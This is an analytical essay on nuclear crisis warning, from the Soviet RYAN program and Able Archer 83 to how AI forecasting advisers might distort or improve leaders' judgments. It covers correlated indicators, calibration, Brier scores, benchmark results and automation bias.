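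The score measured strength, and it bore on intent only because KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. Because the American score was fixed, a fall in Soviet currency reserves could move the Soviet score closer to the danger line even if nothing had changed in Washington. A leader might easily have mistaken a score of 45 for a measure of American hostility. The board suspects that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

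### Operation RYAN

The KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. In May 1981 its head, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. Historians usually use the name RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", for the operation that followed. The board uses a longer form, VRYAN, for both the operation and the computer model.

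In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent instructions to its offices in London and other NATO capitals. Headquarters estimated that NATO would attack seven to ten days after making a preliminary decision to do so. The offices had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Over the years Moscow asked about the flow of gold on Wall Street, the movement of rare paintings, and activity at banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. A KGB catalogue of 292 indicators, which the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* dates to 1984 or 1985, included the White House car park.

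None of the London officers who concentrated on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent. They sent alarming reports anyway, because Moscow demanded them. One report described a local campaign for blood donors, since blood drives were on the list, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the London office read in a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. It sent the story to Moscow in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", without a specific source. The same month a junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles.

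The board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which fear in Moscow produced more reports and the reports produced more fear. The reports should hardly have changed anyone's mind, because officers who have to send alarming news will send it whether or not NATO is preparing for war. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But Moscow could discount the reports properly only if it knew how its officers chose what to report, and the cables didn't include that. The officers' own doubts did not stop the cycle, because they kept sending reports they did not believe.

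### Able Archer 83

The best-known test of this system came in November 1983, at a tense time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. In October the United States had invaded Grenada, and American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. That year it tried out new release procedures and simulated moving its forces from normal readiness to a general alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

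On 8 or 9 November the KGB asked its offices in Western Europe to report on a raised alert at American bases. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, far more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. According to the board, Soviet forces also moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. They suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to say how much. American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

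Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The board thought the officers in charge had been right to do nothing, but had acted on instinct, since nobody had told them what unusual Soviet behaviour might mean.

In two 1984 estimates, analysts in Washington stated "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed their warnings as propaganda. The board objected that the analysts had too little intelligence about the Soviet leadership to be so confident. It wanted them to set out each possible explanation and estimate how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. If Washington wrongly believed that the Soviet leaders were afraid, it might plan its exercises more cautiously than necessary,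 whereas dismissing real fear might lead it to hold an exercise that set off a war. Even an explanation with a 20 per cent chance of being true could therefore deserve most of a leader's attention.

### How close it came to war

*The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article by Miles based largely on the archives of former Warsaw Pact states, argues that the exercise never brought the world near nuclear war. In Miles's account, RYAN was still a research project in November 1983. A month earlier, the head of KGB foreign intelligence had told the Stasi, the East German secret police, that RYAN's "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Officials were still arguing over which indicators to include. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence, considered the project a "burdensome waste of time".

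The Warsaw Pact also understood what NATO was doing. An East German military report described the exercise in detail and explained that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mostly with domestic matters. Miles dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, and a government that feared an attack under cover of the exercise is unlikely to have relaxed then.

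Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The board says the alert ended by 11 November. If that date is right, the alert's timing proves little, because the exercise was over by then anyway. The KGB's archives remain mostly closed, and several of Miles's witnesses were former Soviet officials who might have wanted to appear calm. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* points to a 1983 meeting at which the Stasi's chief, Erich Mielke, called for a substantial increase in the effort to uncover hostile plans. The board also describes a computer model that had been running since 1979, whereas Miles describes a computer project that was years from completion. They may partly be describing different programs, one that compared national power and one that would eventually have sorted the indicators.

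American intelligence records released in 2021 reopened the argument over the 1983 war scare. *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) reported that the Soviet Union had put fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany. War on the Rocks replied that a key passage, in a memorandum by Perroots, described aircraft on alert with a jamming pod, which does not prove that they carried live nuclear weapons. In 2025 the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for declassification, reported that the State Department had republished its official history without the war-scare documents.

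The evidence indicates that Soviet leaders had long feared the United States was gaining a decisive advantage, and that a reporting system reinforced this fear. It does not show that they expected an attack that week, and Miles's evidence about the Politburo suggests that they did not.

The story of a near-war also has a sourcing problem. Miles traces most of it to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. Four books published from 1988 onwards repeated his account, and later writers cited those books and one another, so readers who found the story in many places could easily believe that independent sources had confirmed it. The board used his reporting too. He described an urgent telegram about American preparations for a nuclear strike, but no copy has turned up in the archives.

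### Three indicators with one cause

Warning indicators can mislead in the same way. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is preparing to attack. Its bases then go on alert, its nuclear units change their radio procedures, and its aircrews practise loading warheads. Each of these indicators is five times more likely before an attack than at other times, say 50 per cent compared with 10 per cent.

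If the indicators are independent, each one multiplies the odds by five:

2/98 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 250/98, or about 72 per cent

Now suppose that a single exercise caused all three, and that they never appear without one. Once the first has appeared, the other two are certain to follow and add no information. The odds rise only once:

2/98 × 5 = 10/98, or about 9 per cent

The reason for the gap is easier to see in 1,000 imaginary cases, of which 20 end in an attack:

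| | All three appear before an attack (out of 20) | All three appear with no attack coming (out of 980) | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent indicators | 2.5 cases | About 1 case | 72% |
| One exercise behind all three | 10 cases | 98 cases | 9% |

A system that assumes independence treats the combination as a one-in-a-thousand coincidence in peacetime, when it really happens one time in ten.

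Even 9 per cent may be too high. If the rival holds the exercise every November regardless of its plans, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays near 2 per cent. But an attacker could also use an exercise as cover, as the Soviet Union had when it moved troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. Its own war games always had NATO launch a surprise attack from a large training manoeuvre. The timing alone therefore cannot show whether an attack is planned. Evidence that differs between an exercise and a real attack could help, such as Rupp's reports from inside NATO or the diary of the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, who spent two days of that week in Bonn.

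A language model's summary could leave out the exercise that explains all three indicators. Suppose three agencies each report one indicator, and only the report on radio procedures mentions the exercise, in its last line. A one-sentence summary might read: "The rival has put its bases on alert, changed its nuclear communications and begun practising with warheads." A leader would see three developments from three sources. The model might have dropped the exercise to save space, or it might have searched the files for signs of attack and never retrieved the exercise calendar. If someone then files the summary with the original reports, the next search may return it as a fourth source, much as a newspaper story was passed along to Moscow and became strategic intelligence.

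The same model could also help expose the problem. An analyst could ask it which single event would explain all three reports, and it could search far more schedules and old exercise reports than she could. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analytic software reportedly helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases, reducing the risk that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

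### The theory of synthetic foresight

The theory of "synthetic foresight" predicts that AI advisers will distort crises in a way that recalls RYAN. It starts from a distinction between forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, and foresight, which explores what could happen to prepare leaders for surprises. A system that generates vivid scenarios and attaches a percentage to each one blurs the two. According to the theory, leaders will then treat imagined futures as predictions, which can push a crisis towards war.

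The argument depends on five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| AI can produce detailed scenarios of an adversary's plans | Existing systems already do this |
| Leaders will treat the scenarios as predictions | Experiments on automation bias, mostly in other settings |
| Repetition will make rare paths to war seem normal | Models often escalate in games, but the effect on planners is conjecture |
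| Systems will label ambiguous acts hostile with false certainty | Past intelligence failures by people, and a fictional crisis in South Asia |
| Each side's reaction will confirm the other's forecast | RYAN, inside one government; between governments, a fictional crisis over Taiwan |

Leaders may not accept an AI adviser's recommendations blindly. In a simulated Taiwan crisis hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, players delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations, though delay has its own dangers.

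People judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind, so repeatedly simulating an attack could plausibly distort their judgment. If staff saw a model simulate a Chinese nuclear response to American naval movements every week, they might begin to plan for one routinely. But intelligence services have often thought too little about unlikely disasters. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter found that analysts' reluctance to make bold predictions contributed to the surprise at Pearl Harbor. An AI adviser that kept raising improbable dangers could correct this if it also made clear how improbable they were.

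The South Asian story, set in 2029, is about misreading intent. An Indian system detects night-time fuel convoys and road closures near Pakistani missile brigades, and puts the chance of nuclear signalling at 74 per cent. An analyst points out that the convoys match Pakistan's annual exercise, but ministers order a partial alert. Pakistan's system interprets the alert as preparation for a first strike. This is the same mistake as in the worked example above, except that the intelligence assessment is an animated display instead of a written one. The story makes the danger easy to picture, but it is not evidence that a real system would miss the exercise or that real ministers would ignore the analyst.

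In the Taiwan story, set in 2028, an American system reports an 82 per cent chance of Chinese missile strikes within 96 hours. American forces raise their alert level and disperse their aircraft. China's system interprets this as preparation for an attack, so China mobilises its missile brigades, and the American estimate rises to 95 per cent. ChatGPT helped to write both stories, so their steady escalation towards war may reflect the tendencies of language models more than those of governments.

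The rise from 82 to 95 per cent shows an error such a system could make. It would be justified only if China were about four times as likely to mobilise when planning an attack as when not. But American forces had just gone on alert, so a frightened China would probably have mobilised too. If the probability of mobilising was 90 per cent for a China planning an attack and 80 per cent for a frightened one, the figure should have risen only to 84 per cent. A system that tracks the adversary's moves but not its own side's will keep mistaking reactions for preparations to attack.

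The theory does not treat any of this as inevitable, and accepts that with other designs and institutions AI could support restraint.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's reaction to it makes the predicted event happen. Suppose a leader mobilises whenever the forecast chance of attack is above 30 per cent. His rival, who acts mainly out of fear, attacks 5 per cent of the time if the leader holds back, but 40 per cent of the time if he mobilises.

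An adviser's forecast can affect whether an adversary attacks. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of attack at 5 per cent in each of many similar crises. The leader stays calm, and an attack follows 5 per cent of the time. If the adviser had instead forecast 40 per cent, the leader would have mobilised, and an attack would have followed 40 per cent of the time. Checking past forecasts against events would show either adviser to be accurate, although the higher forecast leads to eight times as many wars.

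Against an aggressor the numbers could be the other way round, with a 40 per cent chance of attack if the leader holds back and 5 per cent if he mobilises. A forecast of 40 per cent would then lead him to mobilise and prevent most of the attacks, so the adviser would look like an alarmist. A forecast of 5 per cent would lead him to hold back, which would raise the chance of attack to 40 per cent, so no single forecast could be right for this leader. The political scientist Michael Handel called a related problem the paradox of the self-negating prophecy, in which a warning that works can make the danger look imaginary afterwards.

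An adviser can avoid both traps by giving two forecasts, one for each thing the leader might do. The leader can see from "5 per cent if you hold back, 40 per cent if you mobilise" that mobilising is the danger and that the adviser believes the rival is afraid. That belief is the judgement about intent he most needs to question.

### An adversary that knows about the model

An adversary who learns which indicators a system monitors can manipulate them. Suppose fuel convoys appear before 50 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of the time when no attack follows, a likelihood ratio of 5. A rival who wants to extract a concession without fighting could send convoys to the border to look threatening. If convoys then appeared 50 per cent of the time without an attack as well, the ratio would fall to 1, but a system trained on earlier crises would still use 5. A rival planning a real attack could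 instead hold monthly exercises until the system learned to ignore them.

As with signals between governments, the signs that take the least effort to produce are the easiest to fake. An AI adviser that relies heavily on news and social media therefore depends on evidence that an adversary can produce in bulk. Secret sources can also mislead. The FBI told the board that American agencies running double agents had sometimes given them material that could suggest a plan for a pre-emptive attack. The board does not say that anyone meant to frighten Moscow, or whether the material reached the people working on RYAN. But an intelligence service that passes on false or selected secrets for one purpose cannot control how they will affect an adversary's warning system.

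Signals of restraint can also be missed. According to Miles, the National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of Able Archer to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. RYAN's planners were interested in signs such as full car parks and officials suddenly leaving dinners. A president who goes about his normal business produces no such sign, so a system that only adds up signs of attack will not record his restraint.

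A warning score that can rise but never fall ignores the evidence provided by an indicator's absence. If an indicator appears before 50 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, it is absent before 50 per cent of attacks and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. Under Bayes' rule, its absence should therefore multiply the odds of attack by 50/90, or about 0.56.

Some violent acts are meant to signal restraint. After American strikes on Iran in 2025, Iran fired at an American base in Qatar but calibrated the attack to avoid casualties, and human analysts took it as a sign that Iran did not want a wider war. Software that sorted events into "hostile" and "peaceful" would probably have labeled the attack "hostile". A language model that also had the casualty reports and the diplomatic background might have interpreted it correctly. Researchers could test this by giving a model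 a description of the same strike with and without that context.

Automation may also make apologies less effective. Just Security cites research suggesting that national security experts are more inclined to escalate after an error such as an accidental shoot-down if an AI-directed system made it than if a human did. They may want to punish the rival for leaving a lethal decision to a machine. A government that truthfully admits its software fired by mistake could therefore still face retaliation.

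## Overconfidence in forecasts of intent

A leader who reads "5 per cent if you hold back, 40 per cent if you mobilise" needs to know how reliable such figures are. Forecasters are often more confident than their record justifies, and the leaders they advise are often more confident still. An AI adviser could correct this overconfidence, since it can make thousands of forecasts and learn from the results, but it could also make a weak guess look like a measurement.

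### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation means overrating one's own ability or chance of success, as when a general expects to take a city in three days and needs three months. Overplacement means overrating oneself relative to others, as when a president wrongly believes that he reads his rival better than the rival reads him. Overprecision means being too sure that one's beliefs are correct, which leads people to give ranges that are too narrow. For example, an analyst might be 90 per cent sure that a blockade will end in five to ten days, when only half the ranges she gives with that much confidence contain the right answer.

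A person can make one of these errors without the others. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Rose McDermott reviews research showing that people tend to overestimate how well they did on difficult tasks and yet believe that others did better. On easy tasks they do the reverse. A leader could therefore be modest about his talents and still show overprecision by being far too sure that an adversary is bluffing.

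*Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Dominic Johnson and colleagues, linked overconfidence to the choice to attack. About 200 people played the leaders of countries in a dispute over diamonds, and predicted beforehand how they would rank among all the players. Their average prediction was better than the middle rank, so as a group they were overconfident. Those with the highest expectations were more likely to attack, and men were both more overconfident and more likely to attack. The players were not real political leaders. The researchers also did not assign confidence at random, so a taste for risk might explain both the high expectations and the attacks.

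Overconfidence may also benefit a state. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulated many states competing for territory, and the overconfident ones came to outnumber those that judged their strength correctly. They fought more often and lost some wars, but they also won fights that states with more accurate judgment avoided. The simulation did not include nuclear weapons, which could make a single mistake fatal. Still, it suggests why leaders might not welcome an adviser who corrects their overconfidence.

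### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they rate 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, since a single forecast of 70 per cent is neither right nor wrong.

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

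Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose an adviser gives a 90 per cent chance to each of many events, and 60 per cent of them happen. The error is 0.1 when the event happens and 0.9 when it doesn't:

0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

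If the adviser had said 60 per cent each time, the score would have been:

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

The overconfident adviser scores worse than someone who gives every event a 50 per cent chance, even though the events were more likely than not to happen. Nearly all of the penalty comes from forecasts that the adviser was almost sure of and got wrong.

Good calibration alone is not much help to a leader. An adviser who gives every event a 60 per cent chance is well calibrated if 60 per cent of them happen, but cannot tell the leader which crises are dangerous. If another adviser could sort the same events into two equal groups, one in which 90 per cent happen and one in which 30 per cent do, and forecast those rates, the Brier score (lower is better) would fall from 0.24 to 0.15.

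### Israel and the war of October 1973

Before the war of 1973, Israeli military intelligence firmly believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and hold off the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the Concept". It was based on good secret information about what Egyptian leaders thought, and for some years it was correct. But in late 1972, President Anwar Sadat decided to fight without those weapons. Egypt already had the weapons it needed to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the eastern bank under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and Sadat planned to break the diplomatic deadlock by doing so.

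The theory seemed to pass a test in the spring of 1973. Egypt appeared to be preparing for war, and Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, took costly precautions. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, judged war unlikely, and no war came. This raised confidence in Zeira's judgement more than it should have, because anyone who always predicted peace would have been right too.

In the autumn, Egypt massed its forces along the canal under cover of an exercise. King Hussein of Jordan warned Prime Minister Golda Meir on 25 September that Syria was ready to attack. In early October a junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might conceal a real offensive, but his superior did not pass the report on. Then the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Israeli analysts could explain each development separately, reasoning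 that the Egyptians were exercising, the Syrians feared an Israeli attack, and the Soviets had perhaps quarrelled with their allies. On 5 October, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked, military intelligence described the Egyptian preparations at length and conceded that they looked offensive. It still concluded that an attack was improbable, because it saw no change in how Egypt judged the balance of forces.

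The analysts had not missed the evidence. They had calculated the chance of an attack as if the theory were certainly true. Suppose that the chance of war was 1 per cent if the theory was right and 40 per cent if it was wrong, and that an honest analyst would have given the theory an 80 per cent chance of being right. The forecast should then have been:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%

An analyst might reasonably call both 1 per cent and 9 per cent "low", but a government might call up some reserves at 9 per cent and not at 1 per cent. Nearly all of the 9 per cent comes from the chance that the theory is wrong, which an analyst who trusts the theory leaves out.

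Zeira believed that his service owed leaders clear and unambiguous estimates. Leaders usually want such estimates, and an AI adviser can provide one by giving a single number. That number is too precise if it does not account for the chance that the adviser has misunderstood what the adversary wants.

### How well experts forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the best-known study of political forecasting. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and wondered what the word "expert" meant. He collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields, most of which would resolve within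 one, three or five years.

As a group, the experts did little better than simple rules, such as predicting that things would stay as they were. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Experts who explained everything with one big idea were the most confident and the least accurate, especially when they made long-range forecasts in their own speciality. Zeira's analysts had made the same mistake with their theory of Egypt.

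Expertise does help with some questions. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that used Tetlock's data, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully check until 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

National security officials are no better calibrated. McDermott cites a 2025 study by Jeffrey Friedman of about 2,000 officials from NATO countries and their partners. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true less than 60 per cent of the time, which is almost the same result as for the adviser in the example above.

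McDermott attributes this partly to a lack of feedback. Weather forecasters predict rain every day and learn by the next morning whether they were right. Leaders get far less practice, and can dismiss a failed prediction as a special case. She recommends that leaders ask explicitly why they might be wrong, and practise doing so before a crisis, because they will feel they have no time once it begins.

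A coherent story also raises confidence. McDermott describes an experiment by Scott Plous in which people thought a nuclear war arising from a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than a nuclear war from any cause. The second includes the first, so it cannot be less likely. A language model can write a coherent account of an adversary's plans in seconds, and each added detail makes the account more convincing even though it also makes it less likely to be true.

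### The forecasting record of AI systems

Some people become very good forecasters with enough practice and feedback. Tetlock and his colleagues found such people in forecasting tournaments that US intelligence funded, and called the best of them superforecasters. The leading AI systems now roughly match them on the kinds of questions used in tournaments.

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of prices, economic statistics and conflict deaths. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, and that one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats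 some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time.

Wilson (2026) reported a similar result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the same questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily explain, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still individually outscored every AI system.

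These results answer most of the older doubts about whether AI can forecast at all, but some doubts about the comparison with superforecasters remain. The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that some models copy the market. When GPT-4.5 received market prices with its questions, it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122. Copying the market earns a good score, but a model advising a leader in a secret crisis would have no market prices to copy.

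### What a model's stated confidence means

The top systems do more than put a question to a chatbot. Cassi's system searches for recent news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models. A leader or analyst who simply asks a model for a percentage may get a much worse forecast.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions that the prediction market Kalshi settled in October and November 2025. Each model received the question, the rules for settling it and an instruction to be well calibrated. When the models were more than 90 per cent confident, they were wrong between 15 and 32 per cent of the time. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a forecaster who gave every question a 40 per cent chance, the share that resolved as "yes", and it did only slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.227 against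 0.240.

GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning got the worst score, 0.433. A misunderstanding is a more likely explanation than Nel's, which is that more reasoning made calibration worse. Nel asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50 per cent only once. If nearly all its answers had been forecasts of "yes", about 40 per cent would have been right, but 65 per cent were. It probably answered "no" to many questions and gave its confidence in that answer instead of the probability of "yes". A reader in a crisis could make the same mistake in reverse, and take "90 per cent" as the chance of an attack when it was the model's confidence that there would be none.

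Newer models forecast better than these. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. A stated probability is therefore informative if the system that produced it has a long record on similar questions and gives much the same figure when asked again.

### Why good averages say little about a rare crisis

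Few questions in these contests resemble the one a leader asks in a crisis. Most are about events rather than intentions, and many resolve within weeks and have plenty of data behind them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low.

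The Brier score makes overconfidence hard to notice because it gives little credit for judging small risks correctly, as accelxr points out in *Automated Oracle*. Suppose the chance of war in each of many crises is 1 per cent. An adviser that forecasts 1 per cent each time scores 0.0099 on average, and one that forecasts zero scores 0.0100. Nobody would see the difference on a leaderboard, but the second adviser would be no use to a government that has to decide whether to prepare for war.

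A government cannot wait for enough crises to find out whether an adviser's forecasts are reliable. If an adviser gives a 5 per cent chance of war in each of five crises and is right about the odds, there is a 77 per cent chance that all five will end peacefully. If the real chance of war is 20 per cent in each, there is still a 33 per cent chance that they all will. Five peaceful endings are therefore only weak evidence that the adviser can be trusted in the sixth crisis. Israeli military intelligence correctly judged war unlikely in the spring of 1973, then made the same judgement before Egypt and Syria attacked that October.

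More capable models may also forecast worse than weaker ones when a trend breaks. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested 28 models on forecasts about simulated countries in a strategy game that included wars and conquests. The models gave ranges for quantities such as how much territory a country would hold. The more capable models gave better ranges for the near future but worse ones for the distant future, because they detected rapid growth and projected it forward. When growth stopped, their high estimates were far off. The same pattern appeared in data on epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation. On yes-or-no questions about the same game, the more capable models had better Brier scores, so those questions alone would not have revealed the problem.

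In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but it then went on "following the trend" and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high. Like the Israeli estimate of 5 October, the forecast included the right alternative but gave it almost no weight. A steady build-up of troops might not cause the same mistake, though. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, the failure required growth that kept accelerating, and more capable models did better on series that rose steadily and then fell.

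Models have also been tested on a real war whose outcome they could not have learned in training. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave several models the news available at 11 moments early in the 2026 conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political signals, and at first they predicted that the fighting would be contained quickly.

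The day before the first strikes, the models all rated strikes as likely, but they differed on whether Washington could put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave this a higher chance, because mediators had reported progress and the military build-up might be a way to gain leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a much lower chance, on the grounds that the United States could not withdraw so large a force without losing credibility. A leader's forecast might therefore have depended on which company's model his staff had bought. Claude's forecast fits what happened, but one success cannot show that it understands American intentions better. The question was also loose, since a government "could" prefer diplomacy and still attack.

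Leaders also need to know how an adversary would respond to each action they might take. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead leaders about the effect of their actions. They tend to mobilise when an attack already looks likely, so attacks may be more common after mobilisation than without it, even if mobilising deters them.

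### Whether AI makes its users too confident

An adviser can be well calibrated and still leave its user overconfident. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, argues that AI will make leaders overconfident in nuclear crises, for example by persuading them that a first strike could destroy more of an enemy's arsenal than it really could. He reports no experiment of his own, but experiments on less dangerous tasks support part of his argument.

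In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They scored about three points higher than people who had worked without it, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often a language model's answers were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people's confidence came closer to matching the model's accuracy.

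The evidence on forecasting itself is more favourable. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. One group's assistant was told to reason like a superforecaster, and another's was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both of the stronger assistants improved people's accuracy, by between 24 and 28 per cent compared with the control group. Surprisingly, the overconfident assistant helped about as much as the superforecasting one. When the researchers set aside one unusual question, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the overconfident one by 29 per cent. With only six questions, a single surprise can change the result, so the experiment is better evidence that assistance helps than of which kind helps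 most.

Older statistical models have helped forecasters too. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) draws on data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which tested whether people predict geopolitical events better when they can see a model's forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues, who took part in the competition, reported in 2023 that skilled forecasters who could see the model's forecasts were more accurate than those who saw only historical data.

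AI advice can make officials' forecasts more accurate while also making officials more overconfident. Suppose an official's forecasts are right 60 per cent of the time without help and 70 per cent with it, while the official's confidence rises from 70 to 90 per cent. The forecasts have improved, but the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 10 to 20 percentage points. In a crisis, the official might choose the right policy more often but drop the precautions that would have limited the damage when a forecast was wrong. Researchers could test for this effect by asking officials to forecast what another government will do, and recording their answers and confidence before and after they consult an AI adviser.

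## Deference to the machine and distrust of it

However good an adviser's record is, the person reading its advice has to decide each time whether to follow it, and can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias means following a machine's advice against better evidence, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is the better guide. Following good advice or ignoring bad advice is not a bias, so a researcher has to know how good the advice was before calling someone biased. Writers often use the terms more loosely, for any reliance on a machine or any doubt about it.

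### Why reducing one error can increase the other

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missiles killed three people, partly because the automated identification failed and crews normally left the system on its automated settings. In an error of omission, the user does nothing because the machine gives no alert. If a warning system monitors roads for fuel convoys and the rival moves its fuel by rail, no alert appears, and an analyst who relies on alerts may never open a report about the trains.

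Suppose an official asks an AI adviser 100 yes-or-no questions and it answers 90 correctly. She can't tell which ten answers are wrong. If she follows the advice 90 per cent of the time, she will accept about nine wrong answers and reject about nine right ones. After a lecture on automation bias, she follows it only 60 per cent of the time. She now accepts about six wrong answers but rejects about 36 right ones, so her total errors rise from 18 to 42. To reduce both kinds of error, she has to get better at recognising wrong answers, for instance by noticing that the adviser has overlooked an annual exercise.

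The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is to learn to catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who checks 100 answers and finds them all correct has a good reason to stop checking. The best AI forecasters now roughly match the best human ones in tournaments, so leaders have more reason to defer to AI than they did a few years ago, and will get less practice at catching its mistakes.

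### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov judged the report false and did not pass it on as an attack. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* attributes the alarm to sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds, which a satellite registered as launches, and adds that people still debate how close such incidents came to war.

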